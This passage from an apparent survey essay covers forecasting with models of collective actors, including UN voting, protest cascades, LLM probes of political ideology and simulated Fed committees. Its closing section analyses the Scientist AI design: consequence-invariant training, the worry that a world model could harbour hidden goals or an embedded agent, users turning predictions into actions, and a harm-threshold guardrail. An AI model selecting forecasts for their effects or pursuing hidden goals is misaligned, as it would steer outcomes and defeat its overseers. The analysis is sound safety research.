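Suppose one component represents talks about North Korea's nuclear programme. If the United States scores 2 as a sender, North Korea 3 as a receiver, "consult" 1.5 as an action and a busy month 2, the component contributes 18 expected events. In a month that scores 0.1, it contributes 0.9. Because many countries can score highly on one component, it can represent a relationship among six countries that a list of pairs would break up. Political scientists have long worried about that problem. *Poisson-Randomized Gamma Dynamical Systems* (2019), a later model of changing counts, cites Paul Poast's article on the misuse of pairs to study events with many parties.

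Schein and colleagues tested the model on held-out periods, using some of the interactions in those periods to predict the rest. The model did better than standard methods of factorising such tables. This is a fair test of whether the components capture real structure, but filling gaps in a month is easier than forecasting the next month.

Other models group countries rather than events. *Hierarchical Infinite Relational Model* (2021) applies one to data from 1950 to 1965 on countries' attributes, such as literacy and purges, and their interactions, such as treaties and tourism. It finds that the data require more than one grouping. One grouping explains geopolitical blocs, electoral systems and types of leadership. Another sets the United States apart because it has many immigrants and foreign students, which is unrelated to its rivalries.

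*No Permanent Friends or Enemies* (2019) tracks how relations between pairs of nations change in the news. In its user studies, 85.5 per cent of participants preferred its trends to those of an earlier model. This is evidence that the trends match what informed readers already think, but not that they predict anything.

### Positions from United Nations votes

Votes in the UN General Assembly come closer to revealing what states want. Researchers used to measure how similar two countries' interests were by how often they voted together, but that figure also depends on what comes up for a vote. Suppose two countries agree on all 40 disarmament resolutions in one year and disagree on all 20 about the Middle East, so that they agree 67 per cent of the time. If the number of Middle East resolutions rises to 40 the next year, agreement falls to 50 per cent even though neither country has changed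 its positions.

In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten give each country a position on one scale in each year from 1946 to 2012. For country i, year t and resolution v, the model calculates

support = βᵥ × θᵢₜ + noise

Here θᵢₜ is the country's position and βᵥ is how strongly, and in which direction, the resolution divides countries along the scale. High support produces a yes vote, low support produces a no, and anything in between produces an abstention. Each year's position starts from the previous year's. The Assembly repeatedly votes on nearly identical resolutions. The model gives these repeats the same parameters, which makes positions comparable across decades.

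The scale mostly reflects attitudes to the liberal order led by the United States. Bailey and colleagues report that it separates real shifts in foreign policy from noise better than the older measures do, and that it correlates strongly with independent measures of liberalism. The choice of measure also changes the conclusions of research on whether democracies avoid fighting each other.

Models of UN voting give each state a position, called its preference, which is the quantity in them most like a goal. Their equation can be derived by assuming that each state votes for the outcome nearest its ideal. But the same votes would result if a foreign ministry told its diplomats to vote as they did last year or to follow their regional bloc. Most UN resolutions are not binding, so a vote commits a state to little and reveals little about what it would give up to get its way. A position near that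 of the United States also doesn't show whether a country would send troops.

A country's position may also belong to whoever governs it rather than to the state. Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll found in 2015 that countries' UN voting changed more when a new leader relied on different social groups for support, especially outside democracies. A model with one position per country would record the change but could not have predicted it from an election result.

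The table lists what each model assumes about a country. None of the models includes a country's beliefs or calculates what the country would do to achieve a goal.

| Model | Data | Hidden quantity | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and colleagues | News phrases about pairs of countries | Types of event, and each pair's weekly mix of them | Detecting military disputes |
| Schein and colleagues | Counts of coded events | Components that link senders, receivers, actions and dates | Predicting held-out counts |
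| Bailey and colleagues | UN votes | A yearly position for each country | Comparison with older measures and with liberalism |

### What goals add to a forecast

A relation or position summarises the past, so these models mostly predict that the future will resemble it. Someone who knows what the parties want can also predict what will happen when their circumstances change. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has built forecasts on that idea since the 1980s. His book *The War Trap* (1981) treats a state's decision to go to war as the choice of a single strong leader, but his forecasting model usually divides the state into leaders, ministries and factions and treats each as one rational actor.

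Experts first supply numbers for each party: the outcome it prefers on a scale, its influence, and how much it cares about the issue. The invented Russian dispute about Turkish fruit could look like this, with 0 for no restrictions and 100 for a complete ban:

| Party | Preferred outcome | Influence | Importance of the issue | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture ministry | 90 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
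| President's office | 70 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Trade ministry | 20 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |

The weight is influence times importance. A first forecast is the weighted median, the outcome with no more than half the total weight on either side, which is 70 here. Suppose a drought gives the agriculture ministry more urgent problems, and the importance of fruit to it drops to 0.2. Its weight falls to 8, which leaves the trade ministry with just over half the total, and the forecast becomes 20. A model fitted to past events between Russia and Turkey would have no basis for predicting this change.

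Next, the model has each party consider whether to challenge the others. In simplified form, the expected value of a challenge is

s × [P × gain from winning + (1 − P) × loss from losing] + (1 − s) × gain from winning

where s is how much the opponent cares and P is the chance of beating an opponent who resists. If s is 0.8, P is 0.4, winning is worth 1 and losing −1, the value is 0.04. The challenge is just worth making even though the challenger would probably lose a fight, because the opponent might not bother to fight. Parties then compromise or give way, and the calculation repeats with their new positions until little changes.

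Bueno de Mesquita's supporters often say his model is about 90 per cent accurate. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who reviewed the agency's use of the model. Feder reported that conventional analysts' forecasts were also right about 90 per cent of the time, but that the model's were more precise and matched the exact outcome about twice as often. Since the inputs came from the same kind of expert, this suggests that the calculation improved the forecasts. But outsiders cannot check most of them, and there is more than one way to judge whether a forecast of a position on a scale was right.

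The code has also been an obstacle. In 2011, Jason Scholz, Gregory Calbert and Glen Smith tried to rebuild the model from its published descriptions and had to reconstruct parts that were unclear.

*The European Union Decides* (2006), a large independent study, compared rival models on 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals. Every model used the same expert estimates of the parties' positions, their influence and how important each issue was to them. Simple compromise models, which take something like a weighted average of the positions, predicted outcomes at least as well as more elaborate models, including one based on Bueno de Mesquita's idea of challenges. Most of the predictive accuracy seems to have come from knowing what each party wanted, and modeling the parties' strategic reasoning added little or nothing. This may not hold elsewhere, because EU governments negotiate with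 each other constantly and may be unusually inclined to compromise.

### A riot that nobody intended

All these models start with parties that somebody has already identified. A crowd is harder to model, because its members may never have met. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. There is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99.

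The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 people are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody else would join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one participant.

The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob bent on destruction and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker among them. A world model that inferred "the crowd wanted a riot" from the first case would attribute to 100 people an outcome that depended on one of them, and it would predict badly how a similar crowd in another town would behave.

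Granovetter found the same sensitivity in crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is slightly below 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is slightly above. The size of the riot can therefore jump when thresholds vary slightly more, even if the average threshold stays the same.

Thresholds are also latent variables, and nobody can observe them directly in a news report. The model also assumes that everyone can see everyone else and that nobody's threshold changes during the day. Crowds can grow without a cascade, for example when people hear the same shocking news within the same hour and would each have come out alone. Video with reliable timestamps could help distinguish the two, since a cascade requires people to join after seeing others do so.

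### Birmingham, 1963

A movement can contain both kinds of event. In the spring of 1963, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), led by Martin Luther King Jr., campaigned with local groups against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Its plan, called Project C for "confrontation", targeted downtown shops in the weeks before Easter, when a boycott would hurt them most. Volunteers signed cards pledging nonviolence and trained for what the police might do.

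The best evidence that the Birmingham campaign had a strategy is that it delayed its protests until the city had elected a mayor. One candidate was Eugene "Bull" Connor, the segregationist in charge of the police. King wrote in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that the organisers postponed the protests until after the March election, and again when Connor reached a run-off, so that demonstrations would not confuse the issue. Connor lost the run-off on 2 April, and the protests began the next day. The letter is a public defence of the campaign, but the dates are known independently of it. Individual decisions to join or a habit of marching at Easter would not explain a delay that followed the electoral calendar.

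The SCLC could also make commitments. When the businessmen offered concessions in May, King agreed to halt the demonstrations. Fred Shuttlesworth, the most important local leader, objected furiously, but the halt held and the two sides announced a settlement on 10 May. Someone who modelled the campaign as one actor seeking desegregated shops would have forecast the settlement fairly well. To forecast its terms, or how close it came to failing, they would have needed to model King and Shuttlesworth separately and know that King's view prevailed.

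On the night of 11 May, bombs exploded at the home of King's brother and at the motel where the campaign had its headquarters. Crowds gathered, fought the police and set fire to shops while the movement's leaders urged them to go home. The riot happened in the same city as the campaign and over the same grievance, and many reports would call the people in both events "protesters". But nobody had planned the riot or could have called it off by signing an agreement.

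| Record | Cascade of individual decisions | Organised campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written beforehand | No plan, or one that few participants knew about | Targets, dates, budgets and training |
| Timing | People join once they see enough others | Action starts and stops with opponents' moves, such as an election |
| Response to a concession | Nobody can accept it for the crowd | Negotiators accept, and most members stop |
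| Similar events elsewhere | Sizes vary wildly between similar towns | The same tactics appear wherever the organisation works |

News reports usually cover when a movement acts and how it responds to a concession. Its membership lists and minutes tend to appear years later, in archives or court cases, and a secret movement may destroy them. A forecaster working from current news will therefore often have to allow for both possibilities, that the movement is organised and that it is spontaneous. Organisation deserves more weight when the movement's actions follow its opponents' decisions rather than the size of the previous day's crowd.

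### Who the actors are in recent forecasting data

Much of the data for newer forecasting systems does little to distinguish between actors within the same country. *Forecasting Future International Events* (2024) builds a dataset from news articles in which every actor is a country. A language model lists the countries that an article mentions, keeps those central to the event and writes each as a three-letter code. Khrushchev and Biryuzov would share one code, as would King and Connor. However, the dataset also includes a summary of each article, up to ten sentences long, that can name leaders and movements. A system trained on the summaries could learn about them even though the labels contain only states.

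*MDAF* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also compares states, using language models to turn government websites into records of foreign policy. Its first application covers texts about China from the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It counts both statements and actions as policy events, and it follows changes over time but does not forecast. Since the governments wrote the texts, the data are good evidence of official positions but weaker evidence of disagreements behind them.

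The 2026 forecasting work on POLECAT uses records of a broader set of actors, which can include individuals as well as governments. A model trained on these records could in principle represent a leader and a state with separate variables, unless the coders had already attributed the leader's acts to the government.

Another approach uses no list of actors. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains language models on forecasting questions that software writes from news reports. The questions are in plain language and can be about a state, a party or a person. Without such a list, the dataset doesn't show which of these the language model treats as having goals, so a researcher has to examine the model itself to find out.

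## What language models represent about institutions and how well they predict them

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text without being told what the writer believed or wanted. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that the model can still sometimes form an approximate, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. It also argues that this representation influences what the model writes next, much as a person's state of mind influences what they say.

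Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, others believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one author. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. A linear classifier identified the type of author 98 per cent of the time from the network's internal state halfway through a new article. When he started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

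The real models he discussed, now historical, include a 2017 network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. The value of a single unit in that network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy, and setting that value by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

### The author of a joint document

In Andreas's account, an agent with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate and then writes a text. This describes a product review well, but not Norvane's annual report, which lawyers draft, directors sign and the company issues. Andreas acknowledges in a footnote that real training data include text written with no particular intention and text from automated processes.

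A committee writes the encyclopedia, but each article has a single author. Suppose instead that an A-type and a B-type author write every article together and toss a coin to decide who adds the next statement. If the sets of statements they believe, A and B, are equally large and don't overlap, the result looks exactly like the work of one author who believes everything in both sets. A network trained on these articles could not distinguish one confused writer from two consistent ones. The difference matters to a forecaster because if the B-type author resigns, the next article will contain only A-type statements.

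A diplomatic communiqué raises the same problem. A model could predict its wording with a variable for the government, with variables for the officials who negotiated it, or just by learning the usual style of communiqués. Later studies of what models represent have mostly avoided this problem by starting with individual politicians.

### Reading a political position inside a model

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied three small models from 2023, so their results also describe older models. They asked each model for a statement by a named American politician and recorded the activations of its attention heads. Attention heads are components that combine information from different parts of a text, and their activations are the numbers they produce as the model processes the request. The version of Llama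 2 used in the study has 1,024 attention heads.

For each head, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts the politician's position from the head's activations:

predicted position = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The x's are the activations and the θ's are the weights. The true positions came from DW-NOMINATE, which uses voting records to place politicians on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim and colleagues fitted the probes to half of the 552 politicians and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

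In each model, the best head's ranking of the politicians correlated at about 0.85 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was about 0.15. They then asked the models for statements from 400 American news outlets and applied the same probes without refitting them. The predictions correlated at between 0.72 and 0.80 with analyst panels' ratings of the outlets' political slant. The models therefore represent a conservative senator and a conservative news channel in a partly similar way.

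However, probes with a correlation of 0.85 may detect little more than which party someone belongs to. If the two parties are equally large and do not overlap on the scale, a probe that gave every Democrat one value and every Republican another would achieve a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87.

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) repeated the test with Llama 2 and two models from 2024, and added 695 members of the European Parliament. As a control, Nourji had the models spell American politicians' names backwards, a task unrelated to politics, and fitted probes to the resulting activations. The table gives the correlation for the best head in each case.

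| What the probes predict | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Members of Congress, 1999–2005 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Members of the European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Members of Congress, from the spelling task | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The last row shows that much of the signal comes from the name, even when the prompt doesn't ask about politics. The European results are weaker, and the age of the data can't be the main reason, because the probes worked well for Congress in the same years. English-language training text may mention European politicians less often. The Parliament also has many party groups, so a two-way label would help less.

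### A position is not a goal

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the activations affect what a model writes. As the model generated an essay, they changed the activations of the most predictive heads:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

where σ is the standard deviation of the activations and α sets the size and direction of the push. Positive values should make the essay more conservative. Across nine political issues, α had a correlation of 0.61 with how conservative the essays sounded for Llama 2, and of just under 0.4 for the other two models. GPT-4o rated the essays, after the team had checked that its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people.

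This supports both of Andreas's claims, but only for a position on the scale from liberal to conservative. Like a country's position in UN votes, that is not a goal. A news channel could hold the same position because its owner wants to change how people vote or because its editors want to keep their audience, but the owner and the editors would respond differently if viewers moved to the left.

Tianyi Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested how much the direction that Kim and colleagues found affects other tasks. According to Nourji, pushing models along this direction affected how they detected political bias but not how they simulated voters' preferences. If the direction represented what someone wants politically, the push should have changed the simulated preferences too, though it may have been too weak or applied to the wrong attention heads.

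Zhang and Nourji, like Kim and colleagues, started from individual politicians' scores, and the news outlets are the only institutions in their tests. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) concerns a partisan direction inside a language model. Such a direction can separate two parties without representing the aims of either. To find a variable for Norvane's goals, a researcher would need many companies whose goals were already known from other evidence, and voting records do not provide evidence of companies' goals.

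### One question about the Fed or twelve simulated members

A forecaster can ask a language model about an institution as a single actor, for example whether the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates in September. The forecaster can also have the model play each member, then collect the members' votes and apply the decision rule. Neither method requires looking inside the model. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is well suited to comparing the two methods because it has twelve voting members, publishes its decisions and meets eight times a year. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) criticizes many earlier studies for treating the committee as one entity. *MiniFed* (2024), an early simulation of the committee's members, is now out of date.

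*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) used GPT-4o agents to simulate 218 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee from February 2000 to June 2026. Each agent received a member's biography, the economic data available at the time, and the current interest rate, then recommended a new rate. The agents then discussed the economy, and the chair proposed a rate. If a majority dissented, the committee instead adopted the median of the members' preferred rates. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the figures describe an older generation of models.

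The table compares the simulation with three baselines. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the Taylor rule is a formula for setting the rate based on economic conditions.

| Forecast | Average error, all meetings | Right direction, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Right direction, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated members with discussion | 8.3 basis points | 91% | 12.8 basis points | 92% |
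| Same members' opinions, mathematical voting model | 7.5 | 93% | 13.6 | 91% |
| No change | 12.6 | 66% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28% | 35.0 | 66% |

Almost all of the forecasts' accuracy came from the members' individual opinions. Removing discussion reduced the average error slightly, and the voting rule made little difference. When Kazinnik and Sinclair recalculated all 218 decisions under other rules, such as unanimity, the average error stayed between 8.2 and 8.7 basis points.

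That makes it important to know how well a single agent would have predicted. For the April 2026 meeting, five simulated members with neutral views each recommended about 3.62 per cent on average, and the middle of the Fed's actual range was 3.625. Asking one question about "the Fed" might have produced the same number. The main comparison has no single-agent baseline, so it shows that simulated members predict better than simple rules, but not that they predict better than a single simulated agent.

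The decision rule did matter in an experiment on political pressure. Kazinnik and Sinclair had the president demand a cut of a full percentage point and made the simulated chair propose it. The other members voted it down, and the final rate was 3.80 per cent instead of 3.81. When the members also knew about a public campaign for the cut, the rate fell by about 10 basis points. Private pressure failed partly because the researchers programmed the simulation to replace a rejected proposal with the median. Still, a forecaster who treated the Fed as one actor would have no obvious way to distinguish pressure on the chair from pressure on everyone.

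### Forecasting or remembering

GPT-4o could recall the outcomes of 97 per cent of these meetings without being given any economic data. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation did not rely on this recall. The simulation's average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023, and 9.1 for the 22 meetings afterwards. They also point out that nine of the ten largest errors were for meetings whose outcomes the model could recall.

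But the later meetings were easier to predict. Over those 22 meetings, the Fed either cut its rate or left it unchanged, and the middle of its range fell from 5.375 to 3.625 per cent. A forecast of no change at each meeting would therefore have missed by 175 basis points in total, or about 8.0 per meeting, which is slightly better than the simulation. Over the earlier 196 meetings, the same forecast would have missed by about 13.1 basis points per meeting. The simulation was clearly more accurate than this forecast before the training cutoff, but not after it. This could be bad luck, since there were only 22 later meetings, but the simulation's similar errors in the two periods don't show that it predicted equally well in both.

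Forecasts made in advance would settle the question, but there are few so far. On 10 April 2026, the team recorded a forecast of a rate cut at the April meeting and a rate rise at the June meeting. The Fed left rates unchanged at both. A corrected version of the program classifies both decisions correctly, but only in hindsight. The team planned to record its forecasts publicly in the week before each meeting, starting in July 2026.

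*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that another simulation of the committee was 93.75 per cent accurate on meetings in 2023 and 2024, better than MiniFed and a conventional statistical model. The Fed held 16 scheduled meetings in those years, so the figure probably means 15 correct forecasts out of 16. Always predicting no change would have been right only nine times. But the sample is tiny, and the language models may have seen reports of some of the decisions during training.

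Simulated members also tend to share errors, because one language model plays them all. A vote among the twelve agents in *FOMC In Silico* can cancel out their individual mistakes, but not mistakes that come from GPT-4o, the model behind all of them. During the rapid rate rises of 2022 and 2023, the simulated committee set rates almost 16 basis points too low on average. Earlier programs for predicting Supreme Court votes also got different justices wrong in the same cases.

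### Legislatures, courts and a crisis in the Taiwan Strait

A simulated legislature could inherit a model's politics in the same way. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 42 models to vote as an unspecified member of the House of Representatives on 1,221 bills and resolutions. The models' votes placed them across nearly the whole range between the two parties. These votes measure the models' own leanings and do not forecast what the House will do, but they suggest that two simulations of the House could reach different results just because they used different models, unless the description of each member was strong enough to override the model's leaning.

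Elections have a simpler decision rule, since the votes only have to be added up. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reconstructs election results from simulated voters with given social and demographic profiles. The work on justices' legal philosophies described earlier compares two models of individual justices. It does not compare simulating all nine justices with asking one question about the ruling, which would be the obvious test for courts.

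Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Human vs. Machine*, using a crisis game and the now outdated models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan, choosing from 21 possible actions. The language models played the same game, either by stating a team's decision directly or by first writing a discussion among six players.

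GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of the newer GPT-4 on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. The total number of actions and their aggressiveness also depended on whether a model decided for the team directly or wrote the team's discussion first.

The discussions were poor imitations of real ones. Lamparth and colleagues describe the players as maintaining a "farcical harmony", and the results did not change significantly even when all the players were pacifists or all were aggressive sociopaths. Such a simulation has the form of a member model, with named players who talk before they decide, but the players' characters have no detectable effect on the decision. A forecaster could only discover this by changing the members and checking whether the output changed.

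### Whether a group of agents is more than its parts

Synergy is information that several things carry only jointly. If two people each toss a fair coin and somebody records whether the coins match, neither coin alone gives any information about the record, but together they determine it. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses synergy to test whether a group of language-model agents is more than a collection of individuals.

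For two agents, the test divides up what their current actions reveal about their joint next actions:

total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic

The redundant part is what either agent's action would reveal alone. Another version of the test uses a variable V for the whole group:

score = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent k now; V next)

I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. A positive score means the group's present state predicts its future better than the agents' separate contributions can explain.

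This differs from the test for a shared variable at Norvane. Suppose the company is equally likely to adopt a line for or against a price rise, then keeps it while all fifty spokespeople repeat it. The current line gives one bit of information about next month's line, and so does each spokesperson's statement, so the score is 1 − 50 = −49. The group fails badly, although one variable predicts everything its members say. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that collective behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information. By that definition a strict company line is not emergent, but a forecaster should still include it in a model.

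Synergy does not require a goal either. In the town's lawsuit, Norvane is liable only if there was both a contract and a breach. If each finding is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other, each alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the verdict. Both together provide 0.81 bits, which is 0.19 more than the sum of the separate amounts. The extra information comes from the legal rule. Riedl also warns that synergy occurs in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought.

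Riedl's experiments used a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to respond differently. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, mainly with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In the first condition, the agents had only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a personality. In the third, the agents were also instructed to think about what the others might do.

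Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions. The evidence comes from the groups taken together, because only about 3.5 per cent passed the whole-group test individually, when about 5 per cent would be expected to pass by chance. Telling agents to think about others made groups more stable and their agents more distinct. But it did not significantly raise the success rate, and in those groups three agents predicted the group's future error no better than the best two. Synergy alone did not predict success. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as different contributions towards a shared aim.

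### Swapping the people and the institution

None of these methods separates what a model represents about an institution from what it represents about the people in it. A direct test would keep the named people and change their institution, then keep the institution and change the people. For Norvane and its rival Calder, a researcher could describe the same market to a language model four times and ask for next year's price rise. The answers might be:

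| | Working at Norvane | Working at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Norvane's managers | 6% | 3% |
| Calder's managers | 5% | 2% |

Here changing the company changes the forecast by 3 points, and changing the managers changes it by 1. If changing the managers affected the forecast at one company but not at the other, the model might be representing who has the power to set prices.

The researcher would also record activations in all four cases. If a probe for the company's pricing policy, fitted on cases with one set of managers, still worked on cases with another, the model would have a representation of the company that did not depend on those managers. Altering that representation should then change the forecast the way switching to the other company does. Famous names would spoil the test, because Nourji's spelling task shows that a politician's name brings political associations whatever the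 prompt is about. Invented people with detailed biographies would be safer.

Two studies have tried something similar using only the models' outputs, with opposite results. Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the Fed's twelve members with officials who favoured either high rates or low ones. By the end of the year, the two committees' rates differed by 168 basis points. Telling the committee to care only about inflation, rather than about both inflation and employment, changed its rate by only about 6 basis points per meeting. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because the 168 points built up over four meetings in a different economic scenario. At the first of those meetings, the two groups of new members preferred rates 37 basis points apart.

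In Lamparth and colleagues' crisis game, by contrast, replacing the players with pacifists or sociopaths made no significant difference, but including the president's stated priorities did. Including them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

The designs could explain the disagreement. Each simulated Fed official was given a prompt describing his or her policy leanings and made a separate recommendation, which a program combined with the others. In the crisis game, one model wrote everyone's lines. The results may reflect how the researchers set up the simulations more than what the language models represent.

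Neither study measured activations. Kim and colleagues and Nourji did, but without moving anyone between institutions. None of these four studies ran the complete experiment, though another team may have. A researcher could run a first version with existing tools by having a model write as an invented journalist at a liberal newspaper, then as the same journalist at a conservative one, and applying the existing political probes to both. To find out whether the model represents the newspaper as having a goal, the researcher would then have to change something that might matter to that goal, such as who subscribes, and see whether the predicted coverage changes as that goal implies.

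## What institutional agents mean for a predictor designed to have no goals

To forecast whether Norvane will buy its rival Calder, a world model may have to represent what Norvane's managers, or Norvane itself, would gain from the purchase. Scientist AI would have to do this without goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents do from being an agent that predicts in order to influence outcomes. They argue that an honest Predictor can model another party's planning and deception because its answers are estimates of what is true and are not selected for their effects.

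LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from the organisation developing the design, illustrates the distinction with football. A Brazil player at the World Cup could predict the result accurately by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A spectator, who cannot affect the result, has to understand the teams to predict it.

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, the actions available to it, and whether it prefers some outcomes to others. Their design keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. The Predictor's only action is to output a probability, but a probability about a bank or a government can lead people to move a lot of money or troops. Much of the safety case therefore depends on the Predictor having no preferences.

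### Training that ignores what a forecast brings about

The main safeguard against such preferences is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what a released prediction brings about. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of records, and its score depends on how close its probabilities are to those that the records and the prior support. Bengio and colleagues apply the same restriction to choosing between saved versions of the model. Developers could not, for example, publish forecasts about Norvane from several versions and keep the most accurate one, because a version's forecasts might prove accurate only because publishing them moved Norvane's share price.

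The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about what would happen if someone published a forecast. If developers later observe what happens after a forecast is published, they can add it as an ordinary record to the dataset for a new training run.

There is also a mathematical version. Let σ be a way of exchanging possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

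Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y in context x. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the probability of an upward move equals the published forecast, provided that the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in this range is correct once published, so accuracy cannot determine which one to publish. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 would publish 3/4 whenever it was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. An invariant predictor cannot do this. Exchanging up and down turns 5 into −5, so a forecast of 3/4 at 5 requires a forecast of 1/4 at −5. The condition does not rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

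Institutions rarely have such mirror images. A bank's failure and its survival have different causes and prior probabilities, so the formal condition probably constrains forecasts about banks much less than it does in the example. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and leave its exact relation to the informal rule for future work.

### Why ten extra bits do not rule out institutions

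A theory inside the world model could explain the data and also encode hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues consider this possibility in their 2025 proposal, citing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for the concern. They reply that a hidden goal counts against a theory in two ways. Stating the goal takes extra bits, and just ten of them reduce the theory's prior by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The goal also worsens the theory's fit, because a system with limited computing power that uses some of it on a long-term plan has less left for accurate predictions.

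This need not count against institutional agents. The earlier hypothesis that Norvane pursues profit also started ten bits behind, but it predicted prices well enough to make up the deficit by the fifteenth price movement. A hidden goal that changes none of the predictions never makes up its deficit. If a hidden goal instead lowers the probability the theory gives to each observation from 0.80 to 0.79, a thousand observations make the theory about 290,000 times less probable, on top of the initial deficit.

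The penalty therefore falls on goals that explain nothing in the data. Bengio and colleagues (2026) add that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If a hostile state were the best explanation of a series of attacks, the Predictor would also assign a high probability to further attacks, which should make the system more cautious about what it releases.

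Some real institutions have goals that have not yet affected their behaviour. A firm that plans to raise its prices once its last rival closes may behave until then exactly like a firm with no such plan. The prior also penalises the hypothesis that the firm has this plan, although here the threat comes from the firm and not from the AI. The penalty may be small if other firms have done the same, because extending a theory that already describes the practice to one more firm takes few bits. Even at odds of 1 to 1,024, the hypothesis is worth keeping if the harm would be large enough.

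The argument is weaker against Christiano's version of the worry, in which the agent arises inside a short theory rather than being added to a good one. The agent predicts the data well in order to gain influence later, so there may be no version of the theory without the agent that is ten bits shorter. The computation needed to work out what such an agent would do still counts against it, but Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

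### A user who carries out the answers

A user can supply the goal that the Predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal and uses other software to carry out the answers, perhaps without meaning to create an agent. Suppose somebody asks what a cement company would do next if it wanted to bankrupt Calder, follows the answer, reports the results and asks again. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the user's reports serve the same purpose. The user and the software together would pass the earlier tests for a goal, because their actions would change if Calder became harder to bankrupt.

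The proposed defence is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer q, the software around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, has the Predictor estimate the probability of a designated harm H if it releases q and if it releases nothing. The difference is

added risk = logit P(H | release q) − logit P(H | release nothing)

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)] and negative results count as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold returns a symbol meaning that it makes no prediction. A rise in the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.70 on this scale, while a rise from 40 to 41 per cent adds only 0.04, so the guardrail is most sensitive when the harm is otherwise unlikely.

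LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the chance at 55 per cent. But it also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

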